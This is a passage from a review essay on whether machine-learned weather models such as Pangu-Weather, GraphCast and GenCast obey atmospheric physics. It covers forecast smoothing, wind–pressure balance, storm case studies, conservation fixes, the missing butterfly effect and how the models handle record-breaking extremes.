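Pangu-Weather was trained on absolute error instead of squared error, but this reduces smoothing less than one might expect. Suppose the value being forecast will be 30 where a storm strikes and 10 elsewhere. If the storm is equally likely to strike either of two places, forecasting it at one of them and forecasting 20 at both have the same expected absolute error, 20 in total. With three equally likely places, forecasting the storm at one has an expected error of about 27, while forecasting 10 at all three has an error of 20, so the best forecast has no storm anywhere. More outcomes become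 possible as the lead time grows, which is why these forecasts get smoother from day to day.

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023; journal version 2024) found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts had too little energy in waves shorter than about 500–700 km, and that most of the loss came in the first 24 hours. Forecasts from the physics-based model behind ERA5, Pangu-Weather's training data, had energy spectra almost identical to ERA5's when run at the same resolution, so the coarseness of the training data does not explain the loss.

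### Whether smoothing is a mistake

Arguably, the network did what its developers wanted, since they chose to minimise the squared error and the average of the possible outcomes does that. Forecasters also use the average of an ensemble, and accept that it looks unlike any real day. Bonavita partly agrees. He suggests regarding models like Pangu-Weather as tools that optimise particular scores, similar to the statistical corrections that weather centres apply to physics-based forecasts, rather than as simulators of the atmosphere.

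But his own comparison with the average of ECMWF's ensemble shows that the reply explains only part of the smoothing. During the first day the ensemble's members still agreed, so their average kept nearly all of ERA5's detail, but Pangu-Weather had already lost much of it. By day five the members disagreed about large weather systems, and their average had lost more energy at those scales than Pangu-Weather had. Pangu-Weather was therefore too smooth at first and, judged purely as an average, not smooth enough later. From day three to day ten its RMSE was slightly lower than that of ECMWF's single forecast but clearly higher than the ensemble average's.

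Bonavita attributes at least part of Pangu-Weather's advantage in forecast scores to its smoothness. He leaves open how large that part is, because a network may also correct the physics-based model's systematic errors, which would be a real improvement.

Developers can remove the reward for smoothing by training on a score for whole distributions. In the example, an ensemble with half its members at 10 and half at 30 has a CRPS at each place of

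E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′| = 10 − ½ × 10 = 5

A certain forecast of 20 scores 10. The honest two-way forecast now wins, and each of its members can contain a proper storm.

An ensemble can also score 5 if half its members have the storm at both places and the other half have it at neither, because at each place half the members still forecast 10 and half forecast 30. Every member is impossible, though, since the storm can strike only one place. Training a network on CRPS computed separately at each place does not directly penalize this error.

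### Wind, pressure and temperature

Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, because the push from high to low pressure nearly cancels the Coriolis force, the sideways deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. This is geostrophic balance, and it gives the wind speed from the pressure pattern alone:

V = (1/f) × (change in Φ per metre of distance)

Φ is the geopotential, which is g times the height of a constant-pressure surface, and f is 2 × (Earth's rotation rate) × sin(latitude). If the surface drops by 100 metres over 1,000 km at 45 degrees latitude, the balanced wind is about 9.5 metres per second.

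Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated the typical difference between each model's wind and this balanced wind, then subtracted the same figure for ERA5. At day ten the excess was 0.17 metres per second for HRES, 1.76 for Pangu-Weather and 2.08 for GraphCast. NeuralGCM was slightly closer to balance than ERA5, at −0.50. FuXi's excess was 4.9 after only 12 hours and 28.8 at day ten, so by then its winds no longer matched its own pressure pattern.

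Noise could produce such a figure without making the forecast look wrong on a map. The balanced wind depends on differences between neighbouring points, so small errors in Φ become large errors in V. At 45 degrees latitude, a one-metre error in the height at one point produces a false wind of more than 3 metres per second on a grid with points 28 km apart, and nearly 40 metres per second on a 2.5 km grid.

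The vertical check concerns hydrostatic balance, in which the upward push of pressure supports the weight of the air. Warm air takes up more room, so the temperature of a layer fixes its thickness:

Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ = R × T × ln(850/500)

The subscripts are pressures in hectopascals, R is the gas constant for dry air, and T is the layer's average temperature in kelvins, adjusted for moisture. At 270 K the layer is about 4.2 km thick, and each extra degree adds about 16 metres. All the models departed from this law slightly less than ERA5 did. GraphCast's departure at day ten was 19 m²/s² smaller than ERA5's, equivalent to about two metres of thickness. Kasteleyn and colleagues interpret this as another sign of smoothing. But much of ERA5's imbalance comes from interpolation between levels and from data assimilation, so a smaller imbalance does little harm.

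Bonavita examined a part of the wind that matters more for rain. Where winds flow together near the ground, air rises and forms clouds. He calculated the vertical motion implied by Pangu-Weather's horizontal winds over three or four days in September 2023. It was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts at the same resolution, and half as strong as in ECMWF's operational model. Pangu-Weather reproduced the rotating part of the wind, which carries weather systems along, much better.

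He also found that Pangu-Weather's departures from geostrophic balance were smaller than ERA5's, whereas Kasteleyn and colleagues found them slightly larger. The two studies covered different periods and latitudes, and they averaged differently. Kasteleyn and colleagues squared the departures, which gives more weight to isolated noisy points.

The usual scores do not reveal these problems. Kasteleyn and colleagues compared Pangu-Weather's daily errors in 2020 with its daily results on eight of the checks. The strongest relationship accounted for about a fifth of the day-to-day variation, and most accounted for less than a twentieth. A small error on a given day is therefore hardly any evidence that the forecast for that day is physically sound. (The comparison covers different days of one model, so it cannot show whether more accurate models are generally more physical.)

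Each of these checks covers one law that scientists chose in advance. *A Turing test for physicality in AI weather models* (Engelke, Gnecco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general check. It runs several trained models from the same state and treats large differences between their forecasts as a sign that the state is unphysical. The check worked on Lorenz's 1963 three-variable system. In the real atmosphere, though, the forecasts might also differ for a storm that is physically possible but unlike anything in the models' training data.

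### Storms Ciarán and Poly

Storm Ciarán killed at least sixteen people in northern Europe in November 2023. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023) forecast the storm with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two versions of FourCastNet, starting each from the same ECMWF analysis two days before the winds peaked. All four predicted the track well and put the storm's lowest pressure at 951–955 hectopascals, compared with 954 in the analysis.

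The learned models, however, underestimated the strongest near-surface wind. They forecast 25 or 26 metres per second, while the analysis had 34 and HRES forecast 36. The training data again do not explain the error, because ERA5 had 30 and forecasts from the physics-based system behind it did not have the same weakness. Insurers often assume that damage grows with the cube of the amount by which wind speed exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 20, winds of 26 would cause less than a tenth of the damage of winds of 34 (6³ = 216 against 14³ = 2,744).

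Charlton-Perez and colleagues tested whether a broken balance between wind and pressure explained the learned models' weak storm winds. They used a version of the balance that also allows for the curved path of air around a storm. After they smoothed away some fine-scale noise, the learned models were about as well balanced as the physics-based ones. The more likely fault was in the pressure pattern. The learned models had the right pressure at the storm's centre, but the pressure rose too gently around it, and the winds were correspondingly weak. A forecast can therefore satisfy the balance and still get a storm's pressure pattern and winds wrong.

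All four models work at about 28 km, so the underlying problem might be their coarse grids. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts at much finer resolution of Storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. The forecasts come from Bris, a learned model from Norway's weather service with a 2.5 km grid over Scandinavia and its surroundings. Its developers trained it on 43 years of ERA5, then on about three years of fine-scale analyses. The paper compares Bris with the physics-based model that Norway and other northern countries run on the same grid.

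Bris had a lower RMSE for wind than the physics-based model, both near the ground and higher up. In a six-hour forecast, it placed the centre of the storm about 17 km from its true position, compared with 14 km for the physics-based model. But its strongest wind was 23.5 metres per second, compared with 26.4 in the analysis and 26.1 in the physics-based model. At longer lead times, much of the strong wind near the centre disappeared from Bris's forecasts.

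Bris's wind fields were too smooth at wavelengths of 30–300 km, where they had too little energy, and too noisy below 20 km, where they had too much. The noise disrupted the geostrophic balance, and the disruption grew with lead time and altitude. Inflow and rising air did not match at small scales, although they did in the physics-based forecast. When Pasquini and colleagues averaged each point with its neighbours over a square 32.5 km wide, the balance returned close to normal, but this averaging gives up most of the resolution that Bris was built to provide.

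Near the centre of the storm, Bris had the opposite fault and stayed too close to balance, mostly within 5 metres per second, while the physics-based forecast and the analysis both departed from it by up to 15. Storms change through such departures, because unbalanced forces accelerate the air. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that scientists cannot use Bris's output to study how the storm's physical processes develop. They studied only one storm and one model. They have not seen noise this strong in coarser learned models, so it may come from how Bris joins its fine and coarse grids.

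Other evidence is more favorable to learned models. *Does AI Learn Physics?* (Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet on tropical cyclones in every ocean basin where they form. The models always underestimated peak winds, but their storms had the warm core and low-level inflow of real cyclones, and different quantities stayed consistent with one another. The paper's short summary gives no figures for consistency, so the results are hard to compare with the studies of Ciarán and Poly, though they fit what those studies found at larger scales.

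### What developers have repaired

Training models to predict a distribution of outcomes has reduced smoothing. *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared the single-forecast and ensemble versions of ECMWF's AIFS on Storm Éowyn of January 2025 and Storm Amy of October 2025. The ensemble version was more realistic. It still blurred sharp fronts and underestimated the strongest winds, but less than the single-forecast version did. The researchers, all at ECMWF, also report that learned and physics-based models still differ systematically in how far their winds depart from geostrophic balance. The developers of Bris have since trained a probabilistic version with a score that also compares the energy at each wavelength, and this version has better fine-scale structure. Kasteleyn and colleagues have not yet run their checks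 on any ensemble, so their results don't show whether GenCast conserves water better than GraphCast.

Developers can enforce conservation directly. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, added a set of corrections to a coarser version of FuXi. After each six-hour step the program sets negative humidity and rain to zero. It then rescales humidity in the lower atmosphere so that the mass of dry air stays the same, rescales rain to balance the water budget, and rescales temperature to balance the energy budget. For rain, the factor is

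r = (evaporation − increase in water vapour) / forecast rain

with all three totalled over the globe. If 100 units of water evaporate and the air gains 10, then 90 must have fallen. A network that forecast 99 units of rain has its rain multiplied by 90/99 everywhere.

Sha and colleagues trained one version of the network with the corrections and one without. The corrected version conserved mass and energy better and was more accurate, especially at longer lead times. Its rain forecasts improved most, because it produced less false drizzle. This is good evidence that enforcing physical laws need not reduce accuracy.

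However, each factor is the same everywhere it applies, so the method cannot sharpen a front or restore a storm's missing wind maximum. It also guarantees only the global total, so air could still vanish over France and appear over Japan.

NeuralGCM is a more thorough fix. It kept its fine detail and had small drifts in water and energy, but it took about six times as much compute to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather and used a coarser grid.

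### Which uses the violations affect

For many forecasts a few days ahead, the violations hardly matter. Bonavita thinks learned models suit users who depend on large-scale weather and do not need a physically consistent state. Karmouche and colleagues list among the strengths of AIFS its good forecasts of near-ground temperatures during long winter spells of high pressure, when physics-based models have long-standing systematic errors. Such forecasts help with planning for heating demand, for example.

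The same forecast could mislead someone who issues warnings of wind damage. A forecaster who knows that a model tends to underestimate the strongest winds can adjust for it, but needs another source to predict where the narrow band of damaging wind will occur, because none of the four models produced that band for Ciarán.

Physical errors matter most to people who feed forecasts into other models, such as air-quality models. The vertical winds implied by a Pangu-Weather forecast would carry smoke upwards much too slowly. The global conservation fix would not help, because a city's pollution depends on the air above it, not on global totals.

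A forecaster can tolerate an atmosphere that loses 3% of its water vapour in ten days, but if the loss continued, it would ruin a simulation of several years. Sha and colleagues warn that persistent violations of physical laws can make a model's climate drift and eventually make the model unstable.

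## Whether learned models respond correctly to small changes in the weather

Researchers need at least two forecasts to see how a model responds to change, one from the real starting state and one from a state they have altered, whereas they can check conservation or balance in a single forecast. Forecasters depend on that response when they ask whether a storm would weaken over cooler water, or where an aircraft should take measurements to improve tomorrow's forecast. Data assimilation also depends on the response, because it corrects the starting state by calculating how a change there would alter the forecast at the time and place of each observation.

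A network can forecast accurately and still respond wrongly to a small change in the weather. Suppose that tomorrow's river level in a town rises by twice today's rainfall in the hills, and that the town and the hills had equal rain on every day in the records. One network learns to predict the rise by doubling the rainfall in the hills, and another by doubling the rainfall in the town. Both are exactly right on past days and on future days that resemble them. But if 10 mm of rain falls only in the hills, the first network correctly predicts a rise of 20 mm and the second predicts none. Temperature, humidity, wind and pressure are also closely linked in the weather record, so accurate forecasts do not show which of them a network relies on.

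### Disturbing Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, altered the atmosphere in four ways for which theory and observation already supply the answer. They started Pangu-Weather from an average of many winters or summers, which is smoother than any real day in its training data. Left alone, the network would slowly change this average, so they subtracted that change at every step:

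x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

N is the network, x̄ is the average state and f is an optional extra push. If x starts at x̄ and f is zero, x stays at x̄, so any change comes from the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because the training had not ruled this out.

The first experiment warmed the air over the western tropical Pacific by 0.1 degrees a day. The effect spread gradually from the heated region. Winds near the ground converged along the equator, as theory predicts. A chain of highs and lows extended into the middle latitudes, where the heights of pressure surfaces had changed by more than 100 metres by day 20.

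Next they placed a trough, an elongated area of low pressure, at the western end of the North Pacific storm track. A surface storm formed to its east within two days, and by day four the disturbance had reached North America. Smaller storms formed behind it, with warm cores like those of real polar lows. In summer conditions the storms were much weaker and the polar lows did not appear.

The third test was the least like real weather. They lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface by up to 100 metres in one area but left the wind there unchanged, which breaks the balance between wind and pressure. After one hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the wind had reached 10 metres per second and begun to turn clockwise, and after six it blew almost along the pressure contours. Meanwhile, the depth of the low shrank from 100 metres to 58 as the wind gained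 energy. The timing is plausible, because at that latitude the Earth's rotation turns the direction of a pendulum's swing by 90 degrees in about nine hours.

Finally, Hakim and Masanam added weak lows to the summer Atlantic. Lows less than about 5 hPa deep did not intensify, but deeper ones rapidly became hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour from the starting state, a low that had earlier become a hurricane died away. The training data contained no dry tropical atmosphere, so the network could not have produced this result by copying a past day.

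The paper describes the agreement with theory as "qualitatively, if not quantitatively" right. Its four experiments were chosen subjectively and were not repeated in a physics-based model, so the size of the errors is unknown. Still, a network that had only memorised sequences of weather maps would be unlikely to pass all four.

*Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* (2025) added random noise to FourCastNet's starting state. With up to 5% noise, the forecast errors gradually spread out, but with 20–50% noise they narrowed over time. This could mean that the network pulls badly disturbed states back towards weather like that in its training data. But forecasts that began from pure noise still contained some negative values of relative humidity, which are physically impossible.

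### Why the smallest errors should grow fastest

These disturbances were all large. Much smaller ones test a different behavior, usually called the butterfly effect. The term refers to two properties, and learned models have only one of them.

In its weaker sense, the butterfly effect means that small differences grow. If an error doubles every day, halving the starting error makes the forecast useful for one more day, and cutting it a thousandfold adds about ten days. Better measurements would then keep extending forecasts without limit.

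In 1969 Lorenz showed with a simplified model of turbulence that a system with many sizes of motion can behave differently. Errors in small, fast motions grow quickly, then disturb slightly larger motions, and so on up to the largest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors take 7 days to spread from the second-largest motions to the largest, 3.5 days to reach the second-largest from the next size down, and half as long again at each smaller size. The total is

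7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days

Each improvement in the measurements adds less forecast time than the one before, and the total never exceeds 14 days, however small the initial error is. Detailed simulations suggest that the real limit is about two weeks.

Tiny errors in the atmosphere grow in three stages. They first grow where rising moist air forms clouds and releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours two simulations can have entirely different clouds. Gravity waves and the air flowing out of cloud tops then spread the differences, which settle into geostrophic balance. In the last stage, the differences grow along with the large weather systems.

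The evidence for this effect comes from theory and physics-based models, because observing it directly would take a second Earth, identical except for a tiny change. Today's forecasts also begin with errors large enough to go straight to the third stage. The fast growth would dominate only if those initial errors fell to about 10–20% of their present size.

### Tiny errors in learned models

In Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, the two meteorologists compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model. They took five slightly different estimates of the weather on 26 June 2021, shrank the differences to a thousandth of their usual size, and ran both models for three days. They measured how far the five forecasts had drifted apart by the difference kinetic energy (DKE),

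DKE = var(u) + var(v)

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds and the variance is taken across the five forecasts.

In ICON, DKE grew explosively and then slowed to the normal rate. In Pangu-Weather, it grew only 3.1-fold in three days, about the same factor as with full-sized starting differences. It ended about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON, so the differences in wind were roughly 300 times too small. With full-sized starting differences, Pangu-Weather was much closer to ICON. Its DKE was 1.9 times smaller, and the two models placed the uncertainty in similar regions (a correlation of 0.56).

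The earlier test used only one early network, which might not have been representative. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) repeated the test with Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and the hybrid NeuralGCM as well. This time it looked for six signs of the butterfly effect, including fast early growth of small errors, growth in rainy areas, growth at the smallest scales first, and a limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach that better starting data cannot extend.

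Selz and Craig tested whether six learned weather models reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny changes to the starting weather grow quickly at first. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast early growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise. The growth was spread evenly over the map instead of following the rain. It disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when the same network ran on a CPU instead of a GPU, and it shrank by a factor of about five in GraphCast. Fast early growth alone therefore does not show that a model reproduces the butterfly effect.

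After about two days, every model's errors grew at a similar rate to ICON's. Learned models therefore seem to reproduce the slow error growth that matters in today's forecasts, but not the fast growth that would limit much more accurate ones.

Selz and Craig studied a single summer date, chosen for its storms over North America. Their reference is itself a model, but its 2.5 km version simulates storm clouds directly, and the effect also appeared in ICON with grids of 20, 40 and 80 km.

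### Noise in GenCast's ensembles

Models trained to produce ensembles might do better because they learn how uncertainty grows. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post on Springer Nature's website for researchers, describes a test of GenCast by Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and their team in South Korea. They compared a year of GenCast's forecasts with those of HRES and IFS-ENS and separated the wind energy by scale.

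The spread of GenCast's forecasts grew realistically for large weather systems. Below about 400 km, energy gradually increased during the forecast, whereas it decreased in the physics-based models. The rotating and diverging parts of the wind also became equally strong at these scales, as they would in random noise. Kim suspects this is left over from the noise from which GenCast builds each forecast. The team found the same pattern in four versions of GenCast and in the ensemble version of AIFS.

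This study used GenCast's normal ensemble spread, which is far larger than the differences in Selz and Craig's experiments. It therefore tests whether the small scales behave physically, but provides little evidence about what happens to a vanishingly small error.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four ensemble models with IFS-ENS over five days, again from 26 June 2021. In all four, the largest differences between members moved to longer wavelengths during the forecast, as expected. The fast growth of small errors was harder to find. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM failed most clearly. Its members began with less than a tenth of IFS-ENS's spread at 400 km and never caught up. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS began with about as much spread at that scale as the atmosphere allows, so their errors there had no room to grow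 and the comparison could not test how fast they would.

### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause by training networks to run the weather backwards. They gave a network the same data and design as a forecasting one and swapped the two ends of each example:

x(t−Δt) = NN(x(t))

The network, based on Pangu-Weather's design, learned from ERA5 on a grid of about 100 km with 24-hour steps. Its forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill (an anomaly correlation of 0.6 for Z500) for 9.1 days, and its "backcasts" did so for 6.5 days into the past.

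This should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and reversing them turns small errors into enormous ones. Heat spreading along a metal bar is the simplest case. A ripple in temperature with k waves along the bar fades in proportion to

e^(−κk²t)

where κ measures how fast heat spreads. Run backwards, an error of size ε in that ripple grows by the same factor upside down, and reaches size 1 after a time

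t = ln(1/ε) / (κk²)

When a simulation is run backwards in time, a ripple ten times finer grows to the same size a hundred times sooner. Even a computer that keeps 16 digits makes an error in the last one, and the finest ripples in that error soon ruin the calculation. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the equations of simpler chaotic systems backwards, the results blew up in the same way.

A network that predicts the past therefore seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, which gives time its direction. The researchers argue that the network has learned which large-scale pattern usually comes before the present one, rather than reversing the equations. ERA5 also leaves out most of the small, fast motions where friction and mixing act most strongly, so the weather in the dataset is much closer to reversible than real weather.

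Two further results support this explanation. The past was harder to predict than the future in every region, and the gap was widest in the tropics, where heating and mixing in clouds are strongest. The experiment was also repeated with PlaSim, a simple physics-based climate model. Tiny errors grew quickly in PlaSim but not in networks trained on its output, and those networks could also predict its past. Since PlaSim's output involves no data assimilation, this counts against Selz and Craig, who suspected that the analysis data used for training were the cause.

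### A small system with two speeds

The atmosphere is too large for anyone to give a network complete data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore used a system that Lorenz devised in 1996, in which they could record everything. It has 8 slow variables, X, arranged in a ring, and each is linked to 32 fast ones, Y. With the settings they used, the equations are

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of its 32 Y values)

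dYⱼ/dt = −100 Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yⱼ + Xᵢ

X stands for large weather systems and Y for something like clouds. The products make the system chaotic, the terms −Xᵢ and −10 Yⱼ act like friction, and the 20 drives the system.

The twelve networks had the same design and were trained with the same squared-error score. Half predicted forwards in time and half backwards. Some were trained on X alone and others on both X and Y, with snapshots 1, 5 or 10 steps of the equation solver apart. Training on X alone at long intervals corresponds to training on ERA5, while training on both variables at every step corresponds to having perfect data.

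The networks trained on the poorest data behaved like learned weather models. They forecast X well, could predict its past, and lacked the butterfly effect. The networks trained on perfect data had the butterfly effect, and their predictions of the past blew up, as the equations do when run backward. But their forecasts of X were about seven times worse than those of the networks trained on the poorest data.

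Hassanzadeh and colleagues also measured how fast a tiny error in X grows. If the error grows as e^(λt), a larger λ means a shorter doubling time. The doubling times below follow from their values of λ and the usual convention that one time unit in this system is about five days.

| System | λ for X, per time unit | Doubling time of a tiny error |
|---|---|---|
| The equations | 21.9 | about 4 hours |
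| Network trained on X and Y, every step | 26.8 | about 3 hours |
| Network trained on X only, every step | 3.05 | about 27 hours |
| Network trained on X only, every tenth step | 2.81 | about 30 hours |

The values for the last two vary by more than half between starting states, but the gap is far larger than this variation. Leaving out Y mattered much more than lengthening the interval.

The twelve networks shared a design and a training score, so neither can explain why their results differed. In this system, a network trained on squared error reproduced fast error growth when its data contained the fast motions. Many people had blamed squared-error training, which rewards smooth forecasts, for the absence of this growth in learned models, but GenCast also lacks it even though its forecasts are much less smooth.

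### Shorter steps in Pangu-Weather

The same pattern appeared in a real weather model. Pangu-Weather normally combines its four networks, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one separately. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed useful for 9.3 days, and tiny errors grew slowly. Forecasts from the 1-hour network stayed useful for only 2.0 days, but tiny errors grew fast, starting at the smallest scales and spreading to larger ones, much as in ICON.

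They call this growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect. The growth should have started mainly in rainy areas, but it did not. At the smallest scales, the forecasts ended up further apart than is physically possible. The 1-hour network could also become unstable near the poles, so the comparison of error growth covers only latitudes up to 60 degrees.

The loss of skill also has a simpler explanation. The 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day and feeds its own errors back in each time, which is why its developers avoided using it this way. These repeated errors could reduce accuracy even if the network had learned no more physics. The fall from 9.3 days to 2.0 is therefore weak evidence that physical error growth reduces skill.

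The Lorenz system has a similar problem. At equal step lengths, networks that had to predict all 264 variables made first-step errors in X about six or seven times as large as those of networks that predicted only the 8 slow variables. The values of λ are better evidence because they measure how much a network amplifies a difference, whether or not its forecast is right.

### Whether the defect explains the skill

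Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that learned weather models lack the butterfly effect, can predict the past and are surprisingly accurate because they are trained on coarse-grained data, which leaves out the small, fast motions or some of the variables. A network trained on such data can learn how clouds affect large weather systems on average without having to simulate individual clouds, so it avoids the errors that would grow from them.

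A finer grid usually makes a physics-based model more accurate because the model then depends less on parameterisations. The gains diminish, though, partly because the fine motions the model can now represent introduce fast-growing errors. According to this explanation, a learned model benefits from good average cloud behaviour without those errors.

This would make the defect useful for ordinary forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare it to how many physics-based models deliberately leave out sound waves, which slow the calculation and hardly affect the weather. They add that the comparison fails because small, fast motions matter a great deal for weather and climate. They call coarse-graining a feature for forecasts several days ahead but a bug for representing the physics of the atmosphere.

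Hassanzadeh and colleagues have stronger evidence that the networks lack fast error growth than they do for a trade-off between physical behaviour and skill. Several kinds of network, trained on three kinds of data, lacked fast error growth, and it returned when the Lorenz data were complete. The evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from the Lorenz system and the 1-hour Pangu-Weather run, and in both, the better-informed networks also had a harder task. They say the trade-off may be solvable, and one route they suggest is to represent the missing motions through memory of earlier states and well-chosen randomness.

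Someone who trusts models for their record could fairly reply that none of this has lowered a forecast score, because the fast growth does not dominate, on average, at today's level of error in the starting conditions. Selz and Craig give the same reason for not ruling out learned ensembles, but they warn that it may not hold in some extreme situations or in the tropics.

### Sensitivities in simulated convection

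Besides missing fast error growth, a network can respond to changes in the wrong places. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*. They used the physical equations to simulate a two-dimensional fluid heated from below and cooled from above, in which warm plumes rise and cool ones sink, and trained four networks on the results.

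They then chose a result J, the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead, and calculated its sensitivity to every temperature and velocity in the starting state:

S = ∂J/∂x

A large positive value of S at a point means that slightly warmer fluid there would make the target region warmer later. For the physical simulation, an adjoint computed S. This program works backwards through the linearised equations and finds the effect of every input on J in a single run. Standard training software can do the equivalent for a network.

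Two maps of sensitivity, a and b, agree in pattern if their cosine similarity

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

is close to 1. A value of 0 means no agreement. The researchers also measured the size of the error relative to the true map, and on that measure a map of zeros, as if nothing in the starting state mattered, would score 1.

| Network | Rank for forecast accuracy | Mean error in sensitivity | Mean similarity to true sensitivity |
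|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | about 0.3 |

All four models forecast well, with average relative errors below about 0.12 even after 100 steps, but three of them had sensitivities less accurate than a map of zeros. In the physical simulation, the sensitive region was a band running back along the edge of the plume that would later reach the target. Swin Transformer, the second-best forecaster, broke this band into patches of opposite sign, so in some places it wrongly had warmer fluid cooling the target instead of warming it.

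Sensitivities describe only very small changes, so the researchers also changed the starting state by larger amounts and reran every forecast. The networks ranked in the same order as before, and each network's sensitivities correctly predicted how its own forecast would change. The sensitivity maps therefore described the networks accurately, and the networks had learned the wrong dependencies.

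The fluid is much simpler than the atmosphere, and none of the four networks is a weather model, although Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet use related designs. But the physical simulation and the networks describe exactly the same system, so differences in resolution or starting data cannot explain the gap. One network reached 0.8, which shows that training on states alone can produce fairly good sensitivities, but it could not be identified from forecast accuracy.

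### Uses that the evidence puts in doubt

Data assimilation is the use most vulnerable to errors in these responses. At each stage of its search for the best starting state, 4D-Var uses sensitivities, which describe how a change in that state would alter the forecast. ECMWF calculates them with its physics-based model. Some researchers now replace that model with a neural network because it is faster and its sensitivities can be computed from the network itself. If those sensitivities are wrong, a pressure reading in the Atlantic could lead 4D-Var to adjust the starting state in the wrong place or direction, and the next forecast would start from that error.

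A map of the inputs that most affected a network's forecast shows what the network used, but it is evidence of what caused the storm only if someone has checked it against physics. The same check is needed before using the map to decide where an aircraft should take measurements. The tests that traced GraphDOP's forecasts back to their inputs therefore support the claim that it learned physical relationships only as far as the results match what meteorologists already know.

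Learned models are also unreliable for studying how far ahead the weather can be predicted. If an agency used Pangu-Weather to estimate the benefit of paying for better satellites, it would find that each improvement in the starting data extends useful forecasts by about as much time as the last. ICON, a physics-based model, would show the benefit levelling off once the starting errors became small enough.

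Ensemble forecasts of next week's weather are at less risk, though Pangu-Weather's spread was somewhat too small even with realistic starting errors, which would make a forecaster slightly overconfident. Hakim and Masanam propose that scientists could try many ideas quickly in a learned model and then test the promising ones in a physics-based model. This modest use fits the evidence well, and the second step would catch a wrong response before anyone relied on it.

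### Tests that could settle the dispute

Researchers could turn Hakim and Masanam's experiments into a measurement by introducing the same disturbances in several physics-based models and checking whether a learned model's response falls within the range of theirs. This would be fairer than requiring an exact match with one physics-based model, because those models disagree with one another.

The best way to test a network's sensitivities would be to apply the design of Chen, Zhan and colleagues to the whole atmosphere. Researchers would train the network on the output of a physics-based model that already has an adjoint. The network and the adjoint would then describe the same system, so their sensitivities could be compared directly. Where no adjoint exists, researchers can use weaker checks, as Chen, Zhan and colleagues did for a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the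 tropical Pacific. They checked whether the network's sensitivities were similar across events, predicted its response to larger changes, and matched known early signs of El Niño.

To test the trade-off, developers would need training data that contain the small, fast motions, such as output every few minutes from global simulations with grids of a few kilometres. If networks trained on such data gained realistic error growth and kept their skill at ten days, the unrealistic error growth and the skill would not have the same cause. If every such network lost skill, Hassanzadeh and colleagues' account would be much harder to doubt.

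The evidence for the butterfly effect would still come from simulations, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreement with a physics-based model does not by itself make a learned model wrong. Better observations could eventually provide a check, but only once errors in the starting conditions had fallen well below a tenth of their present size. If the theory is right, each further improvement would then lengthen forecasts by much less than Pangu-Weather's slow error growth implies, and this would be visible in ordinary forecast scores.

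## Whether learned models can forecast record-breaking extremes

Forty years of data include 1,240 July days for a given place, so a network has about a dozen local examples of even the hottest 1% to learn from. It has no local example of a day hotter than all 1,240. Record-breaking days therefore test whether physics-based models extrapolate better than learned ones, as defenders of physics-based models expect.

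### Rare weather and unprecedented weather

Learned models forecast many rare events well. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies that compared learned and physics-based models, including some hybrids of the two. Learned models mostly did better on temperature extremes and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tended to do better on the intensity of events. Results for heavy rain were mixed.

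Which model was better also depended on the cost of protection relative to the potential damage. In a comparison of AIFS with HRES, HRES caught more extremes and was more valuable where protection is relatively cheap, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms and was more valuable where it is expensive.

Only a few of the 73 studies looked explicitly at events beyond the record. Lorenz's method of analogues could never predict such an event, because it only returns weather that has already happened. A network can produce a higher value than any in its training data, but those data do not determine whether the value will be right. In 2019 Scher and Messori trained a network on the three-variable system that Lorenz described in 1963. When they trained it on all of the system's states, it reproduced the system almost perfectly, but it did very badly on any region of states they left out.

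### The records of 2020

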